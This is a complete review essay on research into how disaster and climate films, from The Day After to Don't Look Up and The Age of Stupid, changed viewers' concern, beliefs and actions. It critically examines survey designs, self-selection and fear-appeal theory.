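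Other news could also have affected the whole sample, which weakens this explanation. On 30 October, Sagan introduced the public to "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the planet. His article appeared in *Parade*, a magazine supplement with around 80 million readers, about a week before Schofield and Pavelchak's first interviews. Newspapers went on discussing the theory, sometimes in articles that compared it with the film. Relations with the Soviet Union were also unusually bad. Schofield and Pavelchak can reasonably infer that the controversy contributed, but their design could not separate its effect from that of other news that month.

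Most of the findings are compatible. People thought more about nuclear war for a few weeks, expected its consequences to be worse and felt worse about it, but kept supporting the same policies. The publicity probably caused much of the extra attention, since non-viewers also thought more about nuclear war. It is unclear from the surveys whether people's sense that they could make a difference changed, or how likely they thought war was.

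### Fear before the film

Powell concludes that the expectation of nuclear war in the country as a whole peaked in 1982, the year before *The Day After*. Powell gathered 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. On average, 40% of people said yes in 1982 and 39% in 1983, and the figure had fallen to 22.5% by 1991.

The peak is doubtful, because Powell averaged questions with very different wordings. Some were about war in the next few years, some about war in the next five to ten, and some about whether war was inevitable. The wording makes a large difference to the answers. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years. A one-point difference between two yearly averages means very little. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the expectation of war was already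 high before the film and did not jump after it. A march against nuclear weapons had drawn hundreds of thousands to New York in June 1982, well over a year before the broadcast.

Better evidence comes from a question that one polling firm repeated in the same words. The share of people who worried "a lot" about nuclear war was 51% in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December, so most of the rise came before the film. The September poll took place three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing everyone on board. The December poll ended 18 days after *The Day After*, and worry had barely changed since September. Powell suggests that worry had reached saturation by September. That may be so, but about 40% of people still did not worry a lot, so worry had more room to rise than support for a freeze did.

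The ranking of national problems did change. In a poll on 8 December, 18% of people named nuclear war or arms control as the country's most important problem, twice the average for 1983, while 52% named the economy. Powell stresses that nuclear war was still far behind the economy. But one would expect such an increase if the film and its publicity had made people think about nuclear war more without making them more afraid of it. The polls offered different lists of problems, so the comparison is only approximate.

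The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war also rose, from 53% of 1,503 people polled by the *Los Angeles Times* in March 1982 to 63% of 2,041 in November 1985. The increase is too large to be chance. It is consistent with what Schofield and Pavelchak found in the weeks after the broadcast, but by 1985 the public had also had two years to take in the idea of nuclear winter.

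## The Day After Tomorrow (2004) and views of climate change

*The Day After Tomorrow*, released two decades after *The Day After*, showed a catastrophe that scientists thought could not happen in the way the film depicted. Researchers questioned its audiences in the United States, Britain and Germany. American viewers were more concerned about climate change than people who had not seen the film, and British viewers were more concerned than they had been before seeing it. But after the film, British and German viewers were slightly less sure that climate change would happen, and one British study found that viewers understood the science less well.

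### The plot and the science

Jack Hall, an American government scientist, warns a conference in Delhi that global warming could shut down the North Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. As this water cools, it becomes denser and sinks. Fresh water from melting ice is lighter than salt water, so enough of it could stop the sinking. Hall expects this in 100 or perhaps 1,000 years, and the vice president objects to the cost of preventing it. A few weeks later the currents fail. Hail the size of grapefruit hits Tokyo, a huge wave floods Manhattan, and giant storms freeze the northern hemisphere within days. The president evacuates the southern states to Mexico and abandons the north, while Hall sets out through the snow to rescue his son from the New York Public Library.

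Reusswig and colleagues compared the film's claims with the science of the time. They classed human-caused warming and melting ice caps as true, a shutdown of the ocean currents as contested but impossible to exclude, and a new ice age as very improbable or false. They classed the wave and the storms, in which the temperature suddenly drops by 150°F (about 83°C), as false.

Scientists disagreed about the film's effect. AlterNet's *Global Warning* (2004) reported that Michael Molitor, who had advised the film-makers, thought the film could achieve more than all the scientific work and congressional testimony put together. Carl Wunsch, an oceanographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought the film made a serious issue look less serious.

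According to the University of Southampton's *Could ‘The Day After Tomorrow’ happen?* (2015), nobody had tested the film's scenario in a state-of-the-art climate model until the oceanographer Sybren Drijfhout did so 11 years after its release. Lab Manager's *Could The Day After Tomorrow Happen?* reports that when the ocean currents shut down in the model, the Earth cooled for 20 years and then resumed warming, but stayed about 0.8°C cooler than it would otherwise have been.

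*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts who met in June 2026 broadly agreed that global warming will weaken the Atlantic currents, but disagreed about whether it can tip them into collapse. In simulations described by the Potsdam institute (PIK, 2025), the currents shut down after 2100 in all nine high-emissions runs, taking 50 to 100 years to wind down after passing a tipping point.

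### Concern

The only national study designed around the film was American. The hypothesis in its National Science Foundation grant was that the film would change how people pictured climate change, from gradual warming to abrupt catastrophe. Many Americans did think of it as gradual. In a June 2004 poll, reported in PIPA's *Eight in 10 Americans Support McCain-Lieberman Climate Change Legislation* (2004), 45% thought the effects would be gradual enough to deal with through cheap measures, and 31% thought the problem was pressing enough to justify significant costs.

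Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) reports surveys of national samples taken a week before the film's release and again four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film, so that there would be enough to compare with those who had not. Leiserowitz's later essay on the study, *The Day After Tomorrow*, also mentions a third survey four months after the release.

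About 10% of Americans saw the film. Among viewers, 83% said they were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. More than 80% of viewers thought it was likely to make the weather more extreme over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more worried and more convinced that climate change was real. They were more likely to support climate policies, to say they intended to change their own behaviour, and to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age. Leiserowitz also reports that the film affected how viewers intended to vote, and attributes this to its unflattering picture of the Bush administration.

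Both groups in the study were highly concerned about global warming, but fewer people in each group actively worried about it. Leiserowitz thinks this difference between concern and worry helps explain why Americans told pollsters they were concerned about it but ranked it low among national problems.

According to Leiserowitz, the differences between viewers and non-viewers remained after controlling for demographic and political factors. These controls address part of the self-selection problem, but not differences such as how closely people follow climate news. The film probably raised its viewers' concern by less than 11 points, unless the publicity also raised concern among people who didn't see it.

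The Norwich survey avoids this problem by comparing the same viewers' answers before and after the film. Lowe and colleagues found that average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, a rise of about a fifth of a standard deviation. 61% of viewers gave the same answer both times, 26% became more concerned and 12% became less concerned. The average was already above 4 before the film, which left little room for a large increase.

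Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified food did not reliably change. The film seems to have left people more uneasy about the environment in general, and perhaps about what humans were doing to it.

### Likelihood

The share of German viewers who thought climate change very probable fell from 42% to 26% after they saw the film, although Reusswig and colleagues had expected it to make climate change seem more probable. Most of those who changed their minds moved to "rather probable", so the share who thought it probable at all fell only from 91% to 89%. Answers to other questions moved in different directions.

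| Answers from German viewers | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change is very probable | 42% | 26% |
| It is extremely dangerous for humanity | 56% | 56% |
| It is extremely dangerous for Germany | 22% | 32% |
| Humans alone are responsible for it | 48% | 44% |
| Humanity can still hold it back, at least partly | 45% | 55% |
| Measures against it are expensive, but necessary and affordable | 62% | 71% |

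After watching the film, viewers saw climate change as less certain but more dangerous for Germany. (Reusswig and colleagues write at one point that the perceived danger to Germany fell slightly, but their figures clearly show a rise.) In terms of psychological distance, the film made climate change seem geographically closer but more hypothetical.

Reusswig and colleagues think viewers expected climate change to be a slow warming that would mostly affect other countries, so watching a sudden freeze in a rich country may have made them less sure that climate change was coming. They admit that this is speculative, but viewers' opinions of the film give it some support. Only 10% called it pure fiction, while 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. Most viewers therefore did not simply dismiss the film, and may have been trying to reconcile it with what they already believed.

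The wording of the question may explain some of the fall. Respondents had to judge how probable "global climate change" was, without being told what kind or by when. Before the film, most people probably took this to mean gradual warming. Afterwards, some may have been thinking of an ice age, which is less likely. Their answers could therefore have fallen even if they were just as convinced that the planet was warming. Separate questions about a few degrees of warming and a sudden freeze would have settled this.

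Viewers in Norwich rated the likelihood of climate change in their own lifetime at an average of 5.55 before the film and 5.32 after it, on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). Lowe and colleagues summarise this as a fall in belief that climate change would cause extreme events, which is more than their data show. They asked about the sudden climate change shown in the film only after the screening, so they could not tell whether belief in it had risen or fallen.

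The average answer to that later question was 4.34, close to the middle of the scale. Viewers had just watched a scenario that scientists considered largely impossible, and on average they thought it about as likely as not. A month later, most of the 11 people in the discussion groups said the events in the film had no chance of coming true. One said it was hard to tell "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

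### Why American viewers seemed more convinced

American viewers were more convinced than non-viewers that climate change was real, whereas Germans became less certain after seeing the film. The results may differ because the American study compared viewers with non-viewers, and Americans who were already convinced may have been more likely to see the film. The two publics also started from different positions. In the PIPA poll, 23% of Americans did not want to take costly steps until they were sure that global warming was really a problem. A film that treats climate change as real could persuade some of these doubters, but make Germans who already had a different picture of climate change less certain.

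The German data are weak evidence that the film persuaded some doubters. Before the film, 99 people thought climate change was improbable, and 51 of them called it probable afterwards. Of the 1,004 who had thought it probable, only 78 moved the other way. But people often answer the same question slightly differently the second time, and a doubter who does so is likely to move towards the majority view. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many doubters the film persuaded.

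The fall in certainty lasted at least a few weeks. Among 99 German viewers who answered the question all three times, 48 thought climate change very probable before the film, 30 immediately afterwards and 33 about four weeks later. The number who thought it improbable rose from 7 to 12 between the first interview and the last. This was a small group, made up of the people most willing to be interviewed again.

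### How concern can rise while belief falls

Concern depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of serious climate change in her lifetime and rates the harm at 5 out of 10. After the film, she lowers the chance to 55% but raises the harm to 7. Multiplying the two gives 3.0 before the film and 3.85 after it, so she has reason to be more concerned. The German answers about danger to Germany fit this pattern.

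Few people do this arithmetic. A more important factor is probably that images affect feelings more strongly than judgements of risk, as experiments on imagining climate disasters have found. The sight of a frozen New York can shake viewers who still doubt that it could happen. The increase in concern about radioactive waste also suggests that mood played a part, since the film gives no reason to think that such waste has become more dangerous.

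Viewers may also have different things in mind when they answer questions about likelihood and concern. To rate likelihood, they have to judge whether a current can fail and freeze a continent within days, but their concern can be about climate change as a whole, or just about how carelessly people treat the planet. One participant in the Norwich discussion groups said they left entertained rather than "wringing my hands", while another had felt sad about human carelessness.

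### What viewers said they would do

In Norwich, 44% of viewers said they already did something about climate change and would try to do more. Another 25% said they would start with small things such as driving less. Only 4% thought there was no point in doing anything. Fewer than 3% said they would join an environmental group or lobby the government, although many in the discussion groups thought individuals could do little unless governments led.

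A month later, one participant was recycling more, but others said their concern had faded as they got on with their lives. One participant complained that the film finished "without telling you what you could actually do". Lowe and colleagues concluded that viewers were motivated but did not know what to do.

Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge asked British filmgoers how they would divide an imaginary sum of money. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), they questioned some people before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more on reducing greenhouse gases. Nobody answered twice, so an earlier questionnaire could not have influenced the later answers, as it might have in Norwich. But the money was imaginary, so respondents gave up nothing by allocating it to climate change, and people who have just watched a climate disaster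 can easily guess which answer sounds good.

German viewers became more hopeful about what humanity could do, but the share who found it hard to do anything personally barely changed, from 42% to 41%. More of them thought that government and business should play a big part, a reasonable lesson to take from a film in which politicians ignore a scientist until it is too late.

The best evidence of actual behaviour comes from web traffic. Anthony Leiserowitz recounts that he and Sol Hart found higher traffic to six websites about global warming from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites on the day of the release and missed the first week of extra interest. Visitors before the release had not seen the film yet, so the publicity must have brought many of them there.

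### National opinion

The film does not seem to have changed American public opinion overall. Leiserowitz claimed that it had a considerable effect on the people who saw it, but later acknowledged that one film might not be enough to change public opinion as a whole. Even if the film had caused the entire 11-point gap in concern between viewers and non-viewers, it would have raised national concern by only about one point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

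The publicity could have had a wider effect. *The Long Melt* (2015) repeats Leiserowitz's finding that the film received more than ten times as much news coverage as the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. But visits to climate websites had already risen by the time of the first national survey, a week before the release, so, as with *The Day After*, the baseline may have included some of the publicity's effect.

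PIPA found that seeing the film "did not significantly affect attitudes", apparently contradicting Leiserowitz, but its poll had only 753 respondents. If one in ten had seen the film, there were about 75 viewers, and the margin of error on a comparison with non-viewers would be around ten points. The poll could easily have missed most of the differences Leiserowitz found with a larger group of viewers.

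### What the exaggeration cost

Balmford's filmgoers were more willing to pay for emissions cuts after the film but less likely to understand the science. The German survey gives some idea of what viewers got wrong. The share of people who chose waves of cold as one of the most dangerous results of human-caused climate change was about 20 percentage points higher after the film than before. Fewer chose heat, drought, food shortages or species loss, all of which were much better supported by the science.

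The film also drew attention away from the human causes of climate change. In Norwich, 83% of viewers correctly said that fresh water flowing into the Atlantic had caused the sudden change in the film, but only 30% mentioned greenhouse gases. German viewers became slightly less likely to hold humans alone responsible. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that nature is the monster in the film, as Godzilla and the aliens were in Emmerich's earlier ones, and that this makes it harder to see humans as the cause.

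Viewers learned some real science. When Reusswig and colleagues asked them for an example of something they had learned, 19% of the answers were about ocean currents, and many viewers had never heard that these affect the climate. But the same scenes also presented the impossible freeze, and viewers could not tell from the film which was real. They might accept both or reject both, depending on how much they trusted the film.

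Scientists who wanted to use the film had a related problem, which the National Communication Association describes as how to benefit from the attention without losing scientific credibility. *Cinematic Arguments*, a 2006 conference paper, examines how scientists used an obviously fictional film to present the scientific case for concern about global warming. The film let them reach people who would never have read a climate report, but they first had to explain what it had got wrong.

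A more accurate film might have taught its viewers more but reached far fewer people. Three-quarters of the Norwich audience came because they liked the trailer. News coverage can also confuse people. A 2026 study projected that the Atlantic currents would weaken by about 51% by 2100. Channel 4 News reported this as a more than 50% chance of a catastrophic slowdown, according to climatetippingpoints.info's *Is the AMOC closer to collapse than thought?* (2026).

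## Don't Look Up (2021): satire and a divided audience

*The Day After Tomorrow* left some of its viewers with mistaken ideas about climate science. Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* was unlikely to do the same because it never refers to climate change directly, a point Doyle makes in *Communicating climate change in Don't Look Up*. The film shows a comet, and viewers have to make the connection themselves. In one American survey, people who had become absorbed in the film were more concerned about climate change than people who had not seen it. In another, Republicans who had watched it were less supportive of climate action. Neither survey can show that the film caused the difference.

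### What the comet stands for

The astronomers in the film find the comet about six months before it is due to hit. The president dismisses their warning, then backs a technology company's plan to break the comet up and mine it for rare minerals. Her supporters chant "don't look up", and a media campaign spreads the claim that there is no comet. The plan fails, and the comet destroys human civilisation.

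McKay intended the film as an allegory for climate change, but it also fits other subjects. In a post also called *Don't Look Up*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2022) thought it was a powerful metaphor for climate change and even for the COVID-19 pandemic.

Viewers who connect the comet with climate change must decide which of its features apply. Scientists have warned of both dangers, and politicians have put off dealing with both. But Corser (2022), in *Don't Look Up is a wonderful talking point*, notes that, unlike the comet, climate change is caused by humans, is gradual rather than all-or-nothing, and harms some people far more than others. A single successful mission would also have ended the threat from the comet. The journalist Eric Levitz argued in *New York* magazine that the comparison distorts people's picture of climate change and could make political action harder. This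 is plausible, but testing it would require asking viewers what they now expect climate change to be like, and the American surveys mainly measured concern and support for action.

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark described the film as an even better parody of the response to AI than of the response to climate change, and compared the plan to mine the comet with the argument that superintelligent AI is too valuable to prevent. The comparison is weak in places. The film's astronomers are more than 99% sure that the comet will hit, whereas Tegmark cites a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. AI is also built by people, unlike the comet.

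### Who the joke is on

An allegory can help a film-maker reach people who are tired of a subject or hostile to it. In DW's *'Don't Look Up'* (2022), George Marshall, who founded the British charity Climate Outreach, said that people can deal with climate change if a story doesn't trigger their existing assumptions about it. He called the comet "a really clever vehicle".

He was less happy with the satire. Meryl Streep's president strongly resembles Donald Trump, and he thought Hollywood liberals mocking conservatives would alienate some viewers. He would have preferred a president more like Barack Obama, to show that politicians of all kinds had failed to act. Corser, who also worked for Climate Outreach, objected that the film presents the president's supporters as brainwashed fanatics.

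The film's comet gives Republicans a chance to consider scientific warnings without thinking about climate politics, but the president and her crowds remind them of those politics. Viewers who feel insulted also have a reason to argue with the film, which people absorbed in a story seldom do.

Some reviewers thought *Don't Look Up* sneered at ordinary people, while others thought it attacked the rich and powerful people who mislead them. Svoboda, in *The phenomenon of 'Don't Look Up' (Part 2)*, counted 59 reviews, 35 of them mostly positive, and found that a reviewer's politics did not reliably predict whether the review was positive. Three conservative commentators partly endorsed the film.

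### Absorbed viewers

In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne analysed a survey of 2,045 American adults from April and May 2022, about four months after the film reached Netflix. The respondents came from panels of paid volunteers, with quotas and weights to match the census. The sample, which Merry and Payne call nationally representative, therefore resembles the population in age, education and race but is not random.

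Merry and Payne give more detail in their earlier chapter in Buckley, Clayton and colleagues' *Faculty Research Report on American Public Opinion* (2023). About 23% of respondents, or roughly 470 people, had seen the film. These viewers rated three statements about how easily they could picture the events, how easily they could picture themselves in the scene, and how mentally involved they had been. Merry and Payne averaged the ratings into an absorption score from 1 to 5, sorted viewers into low, moderate and high groups, and compared each group with non-viewers.

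Highly absorbed viewers, who scored 4 or more, were more concerned about climate change than non-viewers, more motivated to act on it, more supportive of government action, and more confident that they could take useful steps themselves. They were no more likely to think that cutting their own emissions would make a difference, or that humanity could still stop climate change. The 2023 chapter shows these results in charts without printing the coefficients, so readers can tell which differences are statistically significant but not exactly how large they are.

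The moderately absorbed viewers are more puzzling, because they were less motivated than people who had not seen the film and less confident that they could do anything useful. Merry and Payne suggest that viewers stop arguing with a film only when it absorbs them deeply.

A simpler explanation is that the film has no effect. Suppose that 60% of non-viewers feel motivated to act on climate change, and so do 60 of 100 viewers, the same 60 as before they watched. Suppose also that people who already care about the subject find the film more absorbing, so that 37 of the 50 most absorbed viewers are motivated (74%), compared with 23 of the other 50 (46%). The more absorbed group would then be 14 points above the non-viewers and the less absorbed group 14 points below, even though the film had changed nobody's motivation.

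The survey contains some evidence that absorption depended on what people already thought. Strong Democrats had an average absorption score of 4.08, compared with 3.60 for strong Republicans and 3.37 for weak ones. Hardly anyone would become a strong Democrat because of a film, so people's politics must have influenced how absorbed they were, or at least how absorbed they said they were. Merry and Payne took account of party in their analysis, but members of the same party also differ in how much they worry about the climate. The wording of the questions is another problem, because people who already believe that politicians ignore scientists will find it easy to picture the events of the film, even if it bored them.

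Viewers had also often seen the film months earlier. Those who had watched it soon after its release scored 3.92 on average, while those who couldn't remember when they had watched it scored 2.86, so the score may partly measure how well people remember the film.

Merry and Payne write of "durable" changes in attitude, but they measured attitudes only once in this survey, so they could not observe any change. Green and Brock, in their work on absorption, at least asked some readers about their beliefs weeks before giving them the story.

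### Differences within the parties

Merry and Payne also looked at whether absorption was linked to climate views within each party. Among strong Democrats they found no significant link, probably because most were already concerned. Among strong, weak and leaning Republicans alike, the more absorbed viewers were more likely to think the government should follow the recommendations of climate scientists. This is the belief closest to the film's plot, so it is a likely one for the film to have changed. But Republicans who already trusted scientists may simply have enjoyed the film more.

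Some of the other party results are based on very few people. Merry and Payne report that absorption was associated with greater concern among independents who leaned towards either party, but only about eight viewers (1.8%) leaned Democratic and about 30 leaned Republican. The analysis also compared six party groups with strong Democrats on 11 questions, and about three of those 66 comparisons would look significant by chance. The result about climate scientists is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all three Republican groups.

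### Republicans who liked climate action less

Marshall and Lu (2022), in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, reported results from a national survey with over 2,700 responses. Among people who had watched the film, support for immediate government action on climate change was 1% higher for Democrats and 9% higher for independents, but 15% lower for Republicans. Their organisation, Potential Energy, published the figures on 31 January 2022, less than six weeks after the film reached Netflix.

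Marshall and Lu describe these differences as changes the film produced. Their published summary does not make clear whether they questioned the same people twice, compared viewers with non-viewers, or asked viewers whether the film had changed their minds. Only questioning the same people twice would have recorded a change directly.

If the research compared viewers with non-viewers, self-selection is a problem. Republicans who chose to watch a climate satire starring Leonardo DiCaprio were probably friendlier to climate action than other Republicans, in which case the comparison would have hidden some of a backlash instead of creating the appearance of one. But the public row about the film may have attracted Republicans who were already angry about climate policy and wanted to see how Hollywood had portrayed them.

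Chance could also explain some of these differences. Suppose 900 of the responses came from Republicans, 135 of whom had seen the film. The margin of error on the difference between viewers and non-viewers would be about nine points. A 15-point drop would then be too large to attribute to chance, a nine-point rise among a similar number of independents would be borderline, and a one-point rise among Democrats could easily be due to chance.

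### Putting the two surveys together

The surveys measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about Republicans. Marshall and Lu reported an average for all Republican viewers, while Merry and Payne compared more absorbed Republicans with less absorbed ones. Both results could be right if the film persuaded the Republicans it absorbed and annoyed a larger number of others. The same results could also have arisen if Republicans who already disliked climate policy disliked the film too and kept their original opinions.

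| | Share of the film's viewers (Merry and Payne) | Average absorption, from 1 to 5 (Merry and Payne) | Difference in support for action (Marshall and Lu) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats, including leaners | 46% | 3.84 to 4.26 | +1% |
| Independents | 26% | 3.75 | +9% |
| Republicans, including leaners | 27% | 3.37 to 3.60 | −15% |

If the last column does show the film's effect, in percentage points, the gap between Democratic and Republican viewers would have widened by 16 points. Weighting each figure by that group's share of the audience gives a fall in support of about 1.4 points among all viewers. Since 23% of adults saw the film, national support would have fallen by about 0.3 points. A film can therefore divide its audience while changing national opinion by far less than a poll could detect.

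### Attention, comedy and the already persuaded

The film's defenders are right to point to the size of its audience. By 9 January 2022, Netflix subscribers had streamed it for 322 million hours, which Svoboda converts into at most 140 million viewings. By the same rough arithmetic, people bought about 89 million cinema tickets for *The Day After Tomorrow*. *Don't Look Up* also appears to have had the larger American audience, since about 10% of American adults saw the earlier film.

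Joshua Ettinger argued in The Conversation that this popularity matters because audiences consider a topic more important when the media cover it more. But neither survey measured whether people ranked climate change higher among their concerns after the film's release.

The argument for comedy is that jokes bring in people who would avoid a lecture. Republicans made up about a quarter of the film's viewers, so about one American adult in 16 was a Republican who had seen it. That is more than most climate documentaries could expect to reach, though Republicans were a smaller part of the audience than of the population. Republican viewers were less absorbed than Democratic viewers, so the comedy does not seem to have overcome their doubts about the subject.

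Critics complained that the film preached to the converted. This is partly right about the audience, since strong Democrats were the largest party group among viewers and were more absorbed than Republicans. The complaint fits less well as a claim about persuasion. In Marshall and Lu's survey, Democrats who had watched the film hardly differed from those who had not, and in Merry and Payne's, absorption was not linked to strong Democrats' views. People who already agreed with the film may have had little room to agree more.

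They may have gained encouragement from the film. Svoboda lists ten climate scientists, journalists and activists who said in various ways that they "felt seen" by it. This encouragement could keep people working on a problem, but a survey about concern and policy would not detect it.

### Other countries and missing experiments

Most of this evidence is American, and so is the film's satire. Viewers elsewhere may have recognised the president without feeling mocked, so the Republican result may not apply to conservatives in other countries. *Eudaimonic entertainment as new enlightenment* (Bilandzic and Blessing, 2022) used the film in Germany to study a different possible effect. It proposed that watching characters weigh evidence, or fail to, can make viewers more critical of what they hear on any subject. A viewer might then become more suspicious of politicians and talk shows without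 becoming more worried about the climate. Because the study was a small qualitative pilot, it can show what such a response looks like but not how common it is.

Randomised experiments on *Don't Look Up* are hard to find, although they would settle much of the argument. Researchers could test whether the mockery caused any backlash by showing some Republicans the full film and others a cut with fewer of the president's rallies.

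## Whether fear from a film leads to action, and how long it lasts

According to a well-known theory of fear, frightened people act only when they think acting will help. Studies of climate films and stories partly support this theory. However, even the most absorbed viewers of *Don't Look Up* were no more hopeful than non-viewers that humanity could still stop climate change. The studies also suggest that most of a single film or story's effect on people's attitudes fades within one to three months.

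### Threat first, then efficacy

The theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte built from earlier work on fear and persuasion. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a viewer first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect him or her. If the threat seems slight or remote, the viewer does nothing. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials advised most households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought radon was not very dangerous and that their own homes had less of it than average.

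If the threat seems serious, viewers then judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). People who are confident of both try to control the danger by changing their plans or behaviour. Those who doubt either are still afraid, so they try to control the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them.

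According to the model, a more frightening film can therefore lead to less action. Suppose a woman rates the threat of nuclear war at 5 out of 10 and her confidence that protest can help prevent it at 6, and she joins a march. A film then raises her sense of the threat to 8 but leaves her confidence unchanged. She has passed what Witte calls the critical point, where threat begins to outweigh efficacy, and the model predicts that she will now try not to think about nuclear war.

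Feature films seldom recommend a response to the danger they show. Witte expects people who are given no recommendation to rely on their past experience and existing beliefs, so the same film could lead an experienced campaigner to resume campaigning and her neighbour to avoid the news. This also fits the activists and survivalists of the 1980s, who feared the same war but had confidence in different remedies.

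### How well the model holds up

Frightening messages usually persuade people to some extent. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons between people who received a frightening message and people who received a milder one or none, with 19,736 participants in total. The frightening messages had a stronger effect on intentions and behaviour when they explained that the recommended action works. Assuring people that they could take the action made no difference.

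Telling people that the action did *not* work made no difference either, though under the model, fear without a remedy should have made them reject the message. One possible explanation is that Bigsby and Albarracín classified the messages by their content, which people may not have believed.

Many of the messages were also about things like vaccines, sunscreen and secure passwords, which protect the person who uses them. No individual can prevent a nuclear war, so a film-maker cannot honestly assure viewers that their own actions will protect them. The depressive reactions to *The Day After* also fit this research poorly, since people felt less able to help prevent a war but were more likely to say they would try.

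Experiments on climate news support the model better. *Hope mingled with fear*, by Han, Xie and colleagues, reports three online studies with 429, 762 and 1,669 people. Those who perceived more threat were more willing to act, as were those who perceived more efficacy, and fear and hope helped to explain these links. The finding about fear is hard to reconcile with Witte's argument in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) that fear itself leads people to reject a message, and that only their judgements of threat and efficacy lead them to accept it.

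### Years of Living Dangerously

Two studies of the American documentary series *Years of Living Dangerously*, which follows the effects of climate change on people's lives, seem to disagree about efficacy, the sense of being able to do anything useful. *Communicating climate change through documentary film* (Ashley Bieniek-Tobasco and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 73 people in five American cities, held within 24 hours of their watching an episode. Doubts about whether they could do anything useful limited what these viewers intended to do. *The Effectiveness of Narrative Versus Didactic Information Formats on Pregnant Women's Knowledge* (Adebayo, Mhonde and colleagues, 2020) summarises the result more strongly, saying that concern increased and efficacy weakened. But interviews held only after the episode cannot separate doubts that the series caused from doubts that viewers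 already had.

The other study, *The Power of Being Transported* (Bieniek-Tobasco, Rimal and colleagues, 2020), randomly assigned 624 people in a laboratory and 1,391 online to watch either one episode or a control video about diseases that spread from animals to humans. Bieniek-Tobasco's dissertation, *The Narrative Impacts of Climate Change Storytelling* (2019), reports that both perceived risk and efficacy rose more among people who watched the series, so on average an episode did not leave viewers feeling helpless.

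Both findings could be true. A viewer's confidence could rise from 2 to 2.5 on a five-point scale and still be too low for them to act. The experiment measured the two judgements in Witte's model shortly after the episode, and its main results do not include what people did afterwards.

More absorbed viewers saw more risk and felt more able to respond. In the laboratory, a viewer who was one standard deviation more absorbed scored about 0.32 standard deviations higher on perceived risk and 0.26 higher on efficacy. The online figures were 0.22 and 0.17. Democrats and Republicans also differed less when they were highly absorbed. But the researchers could randomly assign only the episode, not how much it absorbed people, so, as with the survey of *Don't Look Up* viewers, these links don't establish cause.

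The dissertation also found that local connections and ordinary people kept viewers engaged, while frightening images and some images of celebrities made them lose interest or argue with the programme. This finding is the closest these studies come to showing people controlling their fear instead of the danger.

### The Age of Stupid after 15 months

Researchers seldom follow a film's audience for more than a few weeks. The longest study here is of *The Age of Stupid* (2009), in which Pete Postlethwaite plays a man in 2055, after climate change has devastated the world. He watches documentary footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. The film-makers said they wanted to turn 250 million viewers into climate activists.

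Rachel Howell surveyed 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again 10 to 14 weeks later, for *Lights, camera … action?* (2011). Howell contacted them again about 15 months after the screening for *Investigating the long-term impacts of climate change communications on individuals’ attitudes* (2014), and received 104 usable replies. The table shows how many of those 104 respondents agreed with each of four statements.

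| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks | 15 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I feel motivated to do something | 94% | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| I can do something to stop climate change getting worse | 89% | 94% | 88% | 87% |
| It is worth lobbying politicians | 89% | 88% | 84% | 80% |
| I do as much as I can | 66% | 52% | 60% | 65% |

The percentages understate the film's immediate effect on motivation, because many people who already agreed came to agree more strongly. By the first follow-up, motivation and the sense of being able to do something had returned to their starting levels, and belief in lobbying had fallen below its starting level. Howell suggests that the fall in belief in lobbying was due to a scandal over British politicians' expenses, which broke between the screening and the follow-up. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how these attitudes would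 have changed without the film.

The last row of the table shows that fewer people thought they were doing as much as they could just after the film, which is the effect a film-maker would want. Fifteen months later, the share who thought so was back to about its level before the film. The average number of climate-friendly actions people reported, out of 13, hardly changed between the two follow-ups (8.5 both times).

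This audience was already inclined to act. Before the film, 82% of the original 241 were very concerned about climate change and 36% were active in a group that campaigned on it. Most already believed they could do something, so the model predicts that fear would lead them to act, and to some extent it did. At the first follow-up, 97 of the 162 credited the film with at least one action, such as turning down the heating. Twenty said it had led them to send a message to a politician, and seven said it had led them to become active, or more active, in a campaigning group.

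After the film, 71% of viewers thought there was at least a two-in-three chance of devastation like that in the film by 2055. Those who thought it more likely also tended to say the film had led them to take more actions, as the model predicts for people who feel able to act. About one viewer in nine described the film's message as depressing or doubted that enough could be done, but these viewers did not take noticeably less action than the rest. Howell thinks they already had enough confidence in their own efforts not to be discouraged by the film. Viewers also described practical obstacles. Among people who wanted to do more campaigning, 71% said they lacked time, and tenants complained that they could do little about insulation.

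Howell could check one promise against later behaviour. At the first follow-up, 20 of the people who stayed in the study had said that because of the film they would take holidays that year without flying. Nine of them flew, and Howell calculates that about ten would have flown if their intentions had made no difference. People who had planned not to fly for other reasons were more likely to keep to their plans.

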